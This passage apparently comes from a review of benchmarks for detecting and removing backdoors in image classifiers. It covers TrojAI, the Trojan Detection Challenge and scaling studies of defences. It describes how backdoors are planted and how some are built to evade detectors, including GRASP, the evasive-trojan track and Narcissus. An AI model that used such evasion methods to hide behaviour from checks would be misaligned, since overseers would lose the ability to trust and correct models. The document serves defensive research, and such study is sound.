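| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 | 1,392 |
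| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | 1,584 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 | 1,583 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 | 720 |
| June 2024 (repair) | 287 | 24 | – | 311 |

The training set shrank on purpose. The organisers wanted detectors that would still work when few labelled examples were available.

For the early rounds, the test team made synthetic pictures by placing a traffic sign in front of a background such as a street scene. To poison a picture, it added a coloured polygon to the sign or the background and changed the label. Some triggers were instead Instagram-style colour filters, which might tint the whole picture sepia. Filters are a problem for detectors that search for a small patch.

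Many triggers were class-specific. A red polygon might make the model classify signs of class 2 as class 3 but have no effect on any other sign. To teach the model this distinction, the team also put polygons on signs of other classes and kept the correct labels. Other triggers worked only in one colour or at one position on the sign, and a model could have up to four triggers.

Class-specific triggers make the search for a trigger much longer, because a model with 20 classes has 20 possible target classes but 380 ordered pairs of source and target classes.

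A detector also has to tell a backdoor from an ordinary fault, since a model that keeps mistaking one sign for another may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples cause similar confusion because they fool clean models too. The test team therefore trained its models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable and released only accurate ones. The team had 2,702 image classifiers left over from the December 2020 and February 2021 rounds alone, either because they missed the accuracy requirement or because the team had trained more than it needed.

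False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and many came from ordinary misclassification. They would probably be more common outside the contest, where nobody removes badly trained models first.

### Scoring a detector

TrojAI's main score was at first the cross-entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the detector's probability that model *i* has a backdoor, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the score over *N* models is:

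$$\text{CE}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower cross-entropy scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was 0.345, half of that. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored adds 2.3 to the sum, and giving it a probability of 1 makes the sum infinite. Entrants soon learned to keep their answers away from 0 and 1, and they spent considerable time adjusting probabilities that were already on the right side of 0.5.

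The programme later switched to the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can do well on it and badly on cross-entropy. In August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times what it would have got by always answering 0.5.

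A user still has to choose a threshold, and a detector that scores well on a test set where half the models are backdoored can raise mostly false alarms where backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In the test set, nine out of ten alarms would be correct. In a repository where 10 of 1,000 models are backdoored, the detector would flag 9 of those and 99 clean ones, so only one alarm in twelve would be correct.

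### Reading the weights or searching for the trigger

Two kinds of detector did best in TrojAI. *Weight analysis* examines a model's weights without running the model on any input. It calculates statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values (numbers that describe the structure of a weight matrix). It then trains a classifier on these statistics from the public models to recognise which models have a backdoor.

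One variant, linear weight analysis, subtracts a reference model's weights from those of each model and rescales the differences. It then selects the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from backdoored training models and fits a logistic regression to them. This is quick once the training is done, but it gives the user only the probability of a backdoor, with no trigger to confirm it.

*Trigger inversion*, the approach Neural Cleanse uses, reconstructs a possible trigger and judges whether it looks planted. This takes much more computation. K-Arm, from a team led by Purdue University, works on one class at a time and favours classes whose candidate trigger is small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

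TopoTrigger, from SRI International, searches for several different candidate triggers and favours those made of few connected pieces. A planted patch is usually compact, but a search without this preference tends to find scattered specks that also make the model misclassify images. A classifier then compares the candidates' shape, colour and effect on the labels with those of candidates from the training models.

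The table gives the scores that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in the image rounds, with the AUC first and the cross-entropy second.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
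| September 2022 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |

Purdue met the target of 0.345 in each of the first four rounds. With 288 test models, an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the February 2021 results do not show that SRI's detector was better than Purdue's.

The report gives image scores for weight analysis only for September 2022, and they vary widely. Linear weight analysis had an AUC of 0.99 and a cross-entropy of 0.10. A detector from SRI that used histograms of the weights and their eigenvalues had an AUC of only 0.68 and a cross-entropy of 0.75. SRI did better, with an AUC of 0.90 and a cross-entropy of 0.41, when it analysed how the weights would change in response to candidate triggered images.

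Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially for large models. But in the last image detection round, the best weight analysis method clearly beat SRI's trigger inversion. This may be because the organisers changed how they made the models. They trained the early classifiers from scratch, so the weights differed greatly from one model to the next. Later they often planted backdoors in pretrained models, which changed the weights only slightly, and a detector could look for the backdoor in that small change.

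The test team also studied which models were hard to judge. For February 2021, it fitted a decision tree to each of the 14 best detectors to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would judge it correctly. The share of training images with the trigger shifted detection accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average, the number of classes by 5.4, and the choice of architecture by 0.5.

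The report contradicts itself on the direction of that last effect. According to the detailed results, backdoors are harder to find when more training images have the trigger, but the summary lists models with a lower share of triggered images among the difficult ones. The data are also thin, with about 300 models representing some 900 million possible combinations of properties. It is therefore unclear whether an attacker who wants to avoid these detectors should poison more images or fewer.

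### Did the detectors overfit?

The test team checked for three reasons a detector can fail on new models: it has memorised the training models, its developers have tuned it to the test set, or it works only on the kind of backdoor used in one round.

It compared scores on the training, test and holdout models of February 2021. The Purdue team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones, and it was the first to beat the round. Without hidden models, the team might have mistaken one of the earlier, overfitted versions for its best.

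Repeated submission did not seem to lead entrants to tune their detectors to the leaderboard. In the three series of submissions that the report shows, scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, as they would have been with such tuning. Teams could submit only about twice a day and did not receive the correct answers, which probably helped prevent it.

Performance transferred less well between rounds. The test team ran detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on models from the other rounds. The Purdue team's August detectors did fairly poorly on the December models and failed on the February ones. Some of its February detectors also worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. SRI's February detectors did well only on the February models, although all three rounds used image classifiers with similar kinds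 of triggers.

Reese and colleagues count the Purdue team's progress as a success of the programme. It shows that a detector can become more general, but an entrant could also do well in a round without a more general detector. A high score in one round is good evidence that a detector will work on unseen models produced by the same process, but much weaker evidence that it will work on models made by other people.

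### Triggers that nobody planted

Some of the false alarms revealed real weaknesses. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker who notices this could use the grass much like a planted trigger. The report calls such weaknesses "natural trojans", although strictly they are not backdoors, because nobody put them there.

Trigger inversion is especially likely to find natural triggers because it looks for an image change that makes a model classify images of one class as another, and natural class features can do that too. According to the Purdue team, natural triggers were common in the August 2020 round, whose models had not gone through adversarial training.

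The team's answer was a filter called Ex-Ray, which runs after a detector has found a candidate trigger that turns class V into class T:

1. Ex-Ray takes clean images of both classes and looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations distinguish them. Swapping the activations of these neurons must make the model classify V images as T, and T images as V.
2. It repeats the search with ordinary V images and V images that have the candidate trigger.
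3. If the two sets of neurons largely coincide, the trigger probably consists of ordinary features of class T, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural. Otherwise, the model counts as backdoored.

Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17–41%, of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and of a detector from SRI by 2–15%.

The filter is right for the contest, where the correct answer depends on whether the organisers poisoned the model, but it is less obviously right for the user. If a sticker reliably makes a car's model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the car is in danger whether or not someone trained the model to do it. The user might prefer a detector that reports both planted and accidental weaknesses and distinguishes between them. Reese and colleagues similarly suggest that methods for finding backdoors could also help to find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

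### Scoring a repair

The round of June 2024 asked entrants to repair models instead of judging them. An entrant received a model without knowing whether it had a backdoor and returned a repaired version, which could include a step that checks or cleans incoming images. The main score, *fidelity*, multiplies the relative fall in ASR by the share of clean accuracy (CA) that survives:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_0-\text{ASR}_1}{\text{ASR}_0}\times\frac{\text{CA}_1}{\text{CA}_0}$$

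The subscripts 0 and 1 again mark the values before and after the repair. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so only lost accuracy counts.

Fidelity avoids several weaknesses of the DER. A defence that does nothing to a backdoored model gets 0 instead of 0.5. A program that labels every CIFAR-10 image "truck" gets about 0.11 instead of 0.58. A complete repair without side effects gets 1 even if the attack was weak, because the score uses the relative fall in ASR.

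Like the DER, fidelity hardly separates a slightly damaged classifier from a badly damaged one. Fine-Pruning and ABL, which tied on the DER against the LF attack, have fidelity scores of 0.78 and 0.76. Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the repaired model classifies triggered images correctly, although the leaderboard lists accuracy on poisoned data separately. Clean models count toward the average too, so an entrant who returns every model unchanged scores 0.5 if half of them are clean.

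SRI's best entry used the 288 training models from September 2022 to learn how to correct the internal activations that a trigger distorts. It also needed 300 clean reference images. The report gives its score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The 0.94 figure is more likely to be right, because it fits the accuracies reported for the same entry if half the models were clean. A version that rejected suspicious images instead scored 0.79, and simple pruning scored 0.52. The test set had only 24 models, so a gap of several points between two entries could be due to chance.

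### What a hidden test cannot show

In their TrojanZoo paper, Pang and colleagues objected that TrojAI tests detectors against fixed attacks, does not disclose which attacks it used, and has no attacker who adapts to a detector. These are real limitations, though the first two follow partly from the purpose of the contest. A buyer does not know which attack was used either, so a detector that needs this information would be of little use to them.

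Hidden attacks make it hard to learn from failures. If a detector misses 30 test models, the entrant can't see whether they all had colour filters or very faint patches. The public training models help only if the detector fails on the same kinds of model there. The test team's study of difficult models provides some of this information, but it appeared in the final report, years after the rounds it analysed.

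The lack of an adaptive attacker is more serious. Researchers in the programme showed this with GRASP, which trains a backdoor to respond only to a nearly exact copy of its trigger. Most backdoors also respond to slightly altered triggers, which helps a gradient-based search find the real one. GRASP removes that help, and it evaded such searches without weakening the backdoor. The organisers tried to make each round harder than the last, and they used colour filters as triggers, which violated many detectors' assumption that a trigger is a small patch. But an attacker who trains against a copy of a particular detector is still a much harder opponent.

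In return, hiding the test models makes the results more trustworthy. With BackdoorBench, researchers can run their defence on the published models as often as they like, check the attack success rate (ASR) each time and report the best settings. In TrojAI they could not see the test models, and the Purdue team's overfitted submissions show how much scores can differ between visible and hidden models.

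### A contest about backdoors that are hard to detect

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at NeurIPS 2022 with a $50,000 prize fund, included attackers who try to evade detection. According to its website, the organisers wanted to know how hard it is to find hidden behaviour when someone has tried to keep it hidden. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries.

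| Track | Task | Networks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a network has a backdoor | 3,000, half of them backdoored | AUC |
| Target label prediction | Name the target class | 2,000, all backdoored | Accuracy |
| Trigger synthesis | Mark the position and shape of the trigger patch | 2,000, all backdoored | Intersection over union |
| Evasive trojans | Make 200 backdoored digit classifiers that standard detectors miss | Made by the entrants | Highest AUC of three detectors; lower is better |
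| Final round | Detect backdoors made with a leading method from the evasive track | 1,000, half of them backdoored | AUC |

The networks in the first three tracks classified MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB images. Their backdoors were variants of BadNets and Blended. To make them harder to find, the organisers started from a clean network, kept the backdoored version similar to it, and trained it to ignore patterns that merely resembled the trigger. Each trigger worked on images of every class, unlike TrojAI's class-specific triggers.

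Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) could download the test networks, as its dataset page shows, and they submitted predictions instead of programs. Only the answers stayed hidden. In the practice phase, the detection track allowed five submissions a day.

This was much easier to organise and enter, but depended more on trust. A rule barred entrants in these three tracks from training extra backdoored networks, so that teams with more computing power would not gain an advantage. The organisers relied on entrants' honesty and checked the winners' code. They had to withdraw the first version of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) dataset because of a loophole in the detection track's validation set.

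The next table gives results as percentages, so an AUC of 1 appears as 100. MNTD, one of the three baselines, learns a set of query images and classifies a network by its responses to them.

| Track | First | Second | Third | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 99.98 | 99.96 | 99.5 | 73.7 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Target label prediction | 98.6 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 55.7 | 28.6 | 41.6 |
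| Trigger synthesis | 28.4 | 28.1 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 5.5 | – |
| Final round | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 60.3 | 49.8 | 49.0 |

The winners identified the backdoored networks and their target classes almost perfectly, but they located the triggers poorly. Intersection over union is the area shared by the predicted and real patches divided by the total area they cover. It is the same quantity as TrojanZoo's mask Jaccard similarity. For two patches of equal size, a score of 28.4% means that about 44% of each patch overlaps the other.

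### Evading known detectors and meeting new ones

In the evasive track, the backdoors had to work on more than 97% of triggered images. The best of the three standard detectors had an AUC of 94.1% against ordinary backdoors and 73.9% against the organisers' own evasive ones. The three leading entries reduced this to 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The score was flawed because it gave entrants a reason to push two of the three detectors below an AUC of 50%. A defender can reverse a detector's answers, so an AUC of 30% is as informative as one of 70%. Mazeika and colleagues write that the leading entries still beat the organisers' evasive backdoors after allowing for this. The entries also reduced MNTD to chance level, even though the organisers had trained it on the submitted networks.

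For the final round, the organisers created the networks with the method that had come second in the evasive track. The standard detectors did worse on these networks than on the earlier ones, and two of them performed at chance level, but two new detectors reached an AUC of 100%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to detect.

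That conclusion is sound, but the new detectors had an advantage that few users would have. The winning teams in the detection track and the final round both analyzed the networks' weights. One calculated simple statistics for each layer and trained a small model on them, and the other fed the weights to a classifier designed for time series. Both methods learn from networks already labeled as clean or backdoored, and the detection track supplied 1,000 of these, made by the same procedure as the test networks. Someone who downloads a single model from a stranger has no such collection. Neural Cleanse and ABS don't need one, so they suit that user's situation better. In the final round, they scored 60.3% and 49.0%.

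Reese and colleagues tested linear weight analysis on models from both contests, and their results show how closely such methods depend on how the models were made. Two networks trained from different random starting points may have the same neurons in a different order, so the same position in their lists of weights may correspond to different neurons. One remedy is to sort the weights by size, which makes the lists comparable but discards each weight's position. The table gives the AUC with and without sorting.

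| Models | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI September 2022, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI September 2022, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI September 2022, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the method work on three of the four Challenge datasets, whose networks were trained from random starting weights. It made results worse on the TrojAI models, probably because many of them started from the same pretrained networks, so their weights already lined up. (Another table in the report gives 0.99 for the sorted version on the whole September 2022 round, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) The Challenge scores come from small samples, because the researchers did not have the test answers and instead held back 25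 of the 250 training networks for each dataset. Even so, choosing the better version requires knowing how a model was trained, and a stranger's model rarely comes with that information.

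## Whether benchmark results carry over to larger datasets, newer architectures and newer attacks

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from small images, convolutional networks such as ResNet-18, and old attacks such as BadNets and Blended. Someone using a benchmark to choose a defence may have larger images, a vision transformer, or an attacker who uses newer methods. They have to assume that a defence ranked highly in the usual setting will also work in theirs.

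Most defences scored lower on Tiny ImageNet in BackdoorBench. For a user choosing a defence, a change in the ranking matters more than a drop in scores, because a benchmark could still guide that choice if every defence did worse on a harder dataset but the best ones stayed the best.

### What researchers usually test

Abad and colleagues recorded how defences were tested in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025. Nearly all the papers come from nine leading conferences on AI and security.

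| What the papers test or report | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| An adaptive attacker | About 58% (55% at AI conferences, 67% at security conferences) |
| ASR | About 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Clean accuracy | About 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| How stealthy the attack is | 9 papers, or 5% |
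| The defence's running time | About 5% |

The survey gives two versions of the first figure. According to its introduction, 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but according to its conclusion, 73% were tested *only* on those two. The second version can't be right, because the survey also finds that most defences use three datasets, and at most 27% could do so if the rest used only MNIST and CIFAR-10. The small datasets are therefore very common, but many papers use them alongside others.

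According to the introduction, researchers also almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, which doesn't fit the survey's figure of 58%. But that figure doesn't measure how strong the adaptive attacks were, and researchers have little reason to design strong attacks against their own defences.

The 183 papers include some on text and graphs, which nobody would test on ImageNet. The share of image defences tested on ImageNet-1K is therefore probably higher than 20%.

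BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks. Abad and colleagues name SIG as the newest of the five most used attacks and date it to 2021, but it appeared in 2019. The paper they cite for it is a different one, about detecting backdoors from a model's weights. ABL, from 2021, is the newest of the five defences that papers most often use for comparison. A new defence can therefore stop the usual attacks and outperform the usual defences without being tested against any method from the past four years.

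### The same defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet and two newer ones, AdvDoor and Narcissus. They also ran the defences on models without a backdoor. The 2,798 successful runs took over 170 days of computing time.

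The table shows results at a poisoning ratio of 5%, averaged over networks and attacks, in per cent.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Retrains the model with a fine-tuned copy as its teacher | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| PDB | Plants the defender's own backdoor to override the attacker's | 62.2 | 22.0 | – | – |
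| Trap and Replace | Traps the backdoor in one part of the network, then replaces that part | 53.3 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| I-BAU | Trains the model to resist misleading image changes | 38.6 | 25.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| CBD | Trains a backdoored model first, then a second one that avoids what the first learned | 46.4 | 13.2 | 30.5 | 58.9 |
| BadExpert | Extracts the backdoor into a separate model and uses it to spot triggered images | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
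| Metasift | Picks out a clean part of the training data | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |

PDB and NAD do best on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, PDB keeps clean accuracy at about 99% and the attack success rate below 10%. On ImageNet-1K, PDB has no result and NAD leaves the classifier unusable. Metasift is the only defence that works well there, with high accuracy and an attack success rate near zero on all four networks.

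Abad and colleagues conclude that only Metasift scales to ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift is one of the weakest defences. It leaves the model with 12.2% clean accuracy, and the attack still succeeds on almost half of the triggered images. Someone choosing a defence from the CIFAR-100 results would therefore have rejected the only one that worked on ImageNet.

It's unclear why Metasift does so much better on the harder dataset, though it may leave too few CIFAR-100 images to train on. The tests didn't include CIFAR-10, the most common dataset in the papers, so they don't directly show how a CIFAR-10 ranking would change.

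NAD's accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet is what a model gets on 1,000 classes if it gives every image the same label. The ASR of such a model is 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise, so NAD's average ASR of 50% doesn't mean that the backdoor partly works. NAD's averages at other poisoning ratios include 42.9%, or three sevenths, which is what one would expect if three of seven such models gave every image the target label.

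Several defences also make models that have no backdoor less accurate. On CIFAR-100, clean models averaged 79.9% accuracy with no defence, 71.6% after PDB and 68.3% after NAD, the two leading defences. The average was 55.3% after Trap and Replace and 39.6% after I-BAU. These averages are approximate because some runs failed. Models treated with BadExpert averaged 82.4%, more than the undefended models, probably because that average covers a different mix of networks.

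### A consistency score that ignores accuracy

To measure how well a defence carries over between datasets, Abad and colleagues introduced the *mean absolute difference score* (MADS). For each experiment *e*, they take the ASR after defence *d* on each dataset *i*, calculate the mean μ over the datasets, and measure how far each ASR lies from that mean. They then average over all *E* experiments and *D* datasets:

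$$\text{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,D}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left|\text{ASR}_{d,e,i}-\mu_{d,e}\right|$$

If the ASR after a defence is 5% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-100 and 95% on ImageNet, the mean is 40%. The distances from the mean are 35, 20 and 55 points, and the score is their average, 36.7. A lower score means more consistent results across the datasets.

A defence can get a low score without working. An ASR of 95% on all three datasets gives a perfect score of 0. A defence that ruins every model, so that none ever outputs the target class, also scores 0.

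Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the scores closest to zero. But I-BAU reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 1.7%, and PDB had no ImageNet result. Abad and colleagues point out these failures. They also describe Trap and Replace's ImageNet accuracy as near zero, although it is about 14% in their figures.

The score also mixes the defence's consistency with the attack's. Without a defence, Blended had an average ASR of 100% on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on ImageNet with ResNet-18. A defence that did nothing would score about 18 on these figures and look inconsistent, although it behaved identically each time.

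TrojAI's fidelity score would avoid both problems because it accounts for lost accuracy and weak attacks. I-BAU's fidelity on ImageNet would be below 0.03. Comparing fidelity across datasets would show whether a defence remains useful, which matters more than whether its ASR stays the same.

### How much the default settings explain

Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each defence's official code. They call this the only fair and realistic choice, but concede that it probably made several defences look worse than they are.

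Default settings often come from tests on CIFAR-10. For example, *NT-ML* (2025) introduces a defence with two adjustable weights. It compares different values by DER on CIFAR-10 under known attacks, then uses 0.6 and 2 in all its experiments. Such defaults may be wrong for ImageNet, as ANP's defaults may have been for Tiny ImageNet.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) explains why the obvious remedy, tuning each defence on the new dataset, is hard. Defenders can check only clean accuracy, so they can tune only for that, and they need to hold back some of their few clean images to do so.

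Default settings are a better test of some failures than of others. Anyone who applied NAD to an ImageNet model and got 0.1% accuracy would notice immediately and try something else, so NAD's result is weak evidence about how well it could work on ImageNet. A bad setting is a plausible cause of the low accuracy, because BackdoorBench's tests on CIFAR-10 also showed that NAD's clean accuracy collapses when one of its weights is too high.

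BadExpert's failure is more serious because the defender has no reason to change the settings. The model seems normal, with 76.9% accuracy on ImageNet, yet it still assigns 69% of triggered images to the target class. Better settings might exist, but the defender would have no way to recognise them.

PDB, AIBD and Compatibility Clustering did not finish within ten hours on the larger data, and some ImageNet runs needed more than 300 GB of memory. This is a problem for users with little computing power, but it does not show that the defences fail to stop backdoors. The time limit also puts PDB at a disadvantage to defences that repair a finished model, because PDB has to train the model itself, and ordinary training on ImageNet can take longer than ten hours on a single graphics processor.

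The claim that only Metasift works on ImageNet applies only to the defences and settings that Abad and colleagues chose. They list 16 defences but give the number as 15 in the text, and either number is less than a tenth of the defences they surveyed. They chose defences that had public, working code, were easy to integrate, covered the main categories and were mostly recent. Their selection leaves out FT-SAM and ANP, which do well in other comparisons.

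*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) comes closest to a test of fair tuning. In federated learning, many participants train a shared image classifier without pooling their data, and an attacker may be among them. The study varied the training settings of the honest participants under four attacks. It found that earlier research had often chosen these settings arbitrarily, which made backdoors stronger and defences weaker. Some settings improved the balance between accuracy and robustness against all four attacks.

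This supports the objection that poor settings can make defences look worse than they are. But the study mainly concerns how the honest participants train the model, which a user who downloads a finished model can't control. It doesn't show that tuning would make NAD or I-BAU effective on ImageNet.

### Fewer clean images, or the wrong kind

Many defences need clean images, and benchmarks usually supply plenty. BackdoorBench supplies 5% of the training set, which is 250 images per class on CIFAR-10. Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 defences with 100, 10 and 2 images per class. They used BackdoorBench's code with eight attacks, three datasets, four convolutional networks and three poisoning ratios, and repeated each test with ten random selections of clean images, for a total of 122,236 runs.

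They scored the defences by ASR and by two relative losses. One is the share of clean accuracy (CA) that the defence destroys. The other, the *recovery difference ratio* (RDR), compares robust accuracy (RA) after the defence with clean accuracy before it:

$$\text{RDR}=\frac{\text{CA}_0-\text{RA}_1}{\text{CA}_0}$$

An RDR of 0 means the repaired model classifies triggered images as accurately as the original model classified ordinary ones. Unlike the RIR, this score can reach its best value on any dataset, because it accounts for the classifier's original accuracy.

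Dunnett and colleagues compared the newer defences with plain fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, both from 2018. No other pruning method beat Fine-Pruning in median performance. FT-SAM and SAU, which trains the model on altered images that mislead both the original model and the repaired one, beat plain fine-tuning on ASR and RDR but lost more clean accuracy. Most of the other fine-tuning methods showed no clear improvement. The gains over the 2018 methods were smaller than those reported in most of the original papers.

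With fewer clean images, FT-SAM, NAD and several other fine-tuning methods lost much more clean accuracy. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, so it can overfit a handful of images and lose much of what the network had already learned. Pruning, which removes a few neurons and leaves the other weights unchanged, was mostly steadier.

The kind of clean image matters as well as the number. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, held the number at 5% of the training set and tested seven defences against seven attacks with BackdoorBench's code. They compared several sources of images:

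- clean images that the model had seen in training;
- images from the same dataset that it had not seen;
- synthetic images from a generative model;
- images with altered brightness;
- for CIFAR-10, similar pictures taken from ImageNet and reduced in size.

Repairing a model with images from its own training set preserved accuracy best, but sometimes left the backdoor in place, for example when plain fine-tuning was used against Blended. Unfamiliar images could remove more of it. Wei and colleagues suggest that such images push the weights further from their backdoored state, which fits the finding by Min and colleagues that ordinary repairs leave the weights too close to that state. But synthetic, brightened and external images greatly reduced clean accuracy when used with the fine-tuning defences. The loss was somewhat smaller with ANP and NPD, which change the model less.

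The two studies agree that fine-tuning depends more on good clean data than pruning does. A ranking that assumes 250 well-matched images per class therefore favours fine-tuning. A user with 20 photographs from the internet might do better with a lower-ranked pruning method, although it may be more likely to leave the backdoor in place. Both studies used BackdoorBench's code, so their findings are not fully independent and may share any mistakes in it.

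Wei and colleagues also propose a remedy, Guided Input Calibration. It learns a transformation that makes the available images resemble the original training data, using the backdoored model as a guide. They report substantial improvements across different types of clean data.

Dunnett and colleagues found that poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 10% made little difference to most defences, apart from FT-SAM, whereas Wu and colleagues found in BackdoorBench that some backdoors became easier to remove at 10%. Dunnett and colleagues combined results from three datasets and four networks, which may hide an effect that Wu and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

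### Newer attacks are not always harder

In tests by Abad and colleagues, Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023, was particularly hard to defend against. It adds a faint pattern to images of the target class, designed so that a network already associates the pattern with that class. On CIFAR-100, defences that look for unusual pixels or weights tended to miss it. AIBD and Metasift suppressed the attack only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace gave a more usable compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

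Abad and colleagues trained ten backdoored models and checked them with three detectors, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in several networks but missed successful Narcissus backdoors.

However, the evidence on Narcissus comes from one dataset. Its ASR on MNIST and ImageNet-1K was below 2% even without a defence. Poisoning every image of one ImageNet class would have altered only about 0.1% of the training set. AdvDoor also worked well only on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet results that favour Metasift therefore come from BadNets, Blended and WaNet, all from 2021 or earlier. They show that Metasift carries over to a larger dataset, but not that it withstands newer attacks there.

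Narcissus also makes it harder to compare results across poisoning ratios. When the ratio rose from 1% to 5%, the average ASR fell from 36.7% to 22.0% after PDB and from 33.2% to 20.5% after NAD. Part of the fall is probably due to Narcissus, which can't poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100 and so is left out of the average at 5%. The fall therefore doesn't show that more poison weakens the attacks.

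An attack's age is a poor guide to its difficulty. In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, the two hardest attacks to remove were SSBA and Blended, which dates from 2017. Most defences did better against attacks whose trigger changes from image to image than against those with a fixed trigger, although researchers had developed changing triggers partly because defences could find fixed ones.

Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks by where they are hard to detect. WaNet is hard to see in the image but leaves clear traces in the network's internal features. Adap-Blend is easier to see in the image, but its traces in the features are less clear. Grond, a newer attack, is hard to detect in the image, the features and the weights. Testing a defence on three attacks that are hard to detect in different places is more thorough than testing it on ten kinds of visible patch.

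### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

Researchers developed most image defences on convolutional networks. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues, Trap and Replace reduced the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences kept the convolutional networks accurate but greatly reduced the transformer's accuracy. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that defences which work well on convolutional models do much worse on transformers, but it cites BackdoorBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard for this and adds no independent test.

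Transformers aren't always harder to defend. On ImageNet, ViT-B/16 with Metasift kept the highest accuracy of the four networks, and its attack success rate was near zero.

The comparison may also reflect how the models were trained. ViT-B/16 reached 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 without an attack, compared with 72% to 79% for the other networks, which suggests that it was pretrained on a larger dataset. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes the common approach for transformers as fine-tuning a clean pretrained model on poisoned data. Such a model can already recognise ordinary images when it learns the backdoor, while a network trained from scratch learns both together. A defence designed to separate the backdoor from ordinary image recognition during training may therefore fail on a transformer because of the training method rather than the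 architecture.

The same paper reflects a partial change in testing habits. It includes tests on ImageNet-1K and three sizes of vision transformer, but only in an appendix, and BadNets is the only attack used on the transformers. Its comparisons with other defences across different networks still use CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

For large pretrained models, recent results point in different directions. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) introduces an attack on vision encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn images into features for other tasks. The backdoor becomes active when a user fine-tunes the encoder. The paper tests three published defences:

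- MARTINI cut the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 62.0% but left the ASR above 99%. After the user fine-tuned the model on clean data, its accuracy recovered to 91.8%, and the ASR was still 81.5%.
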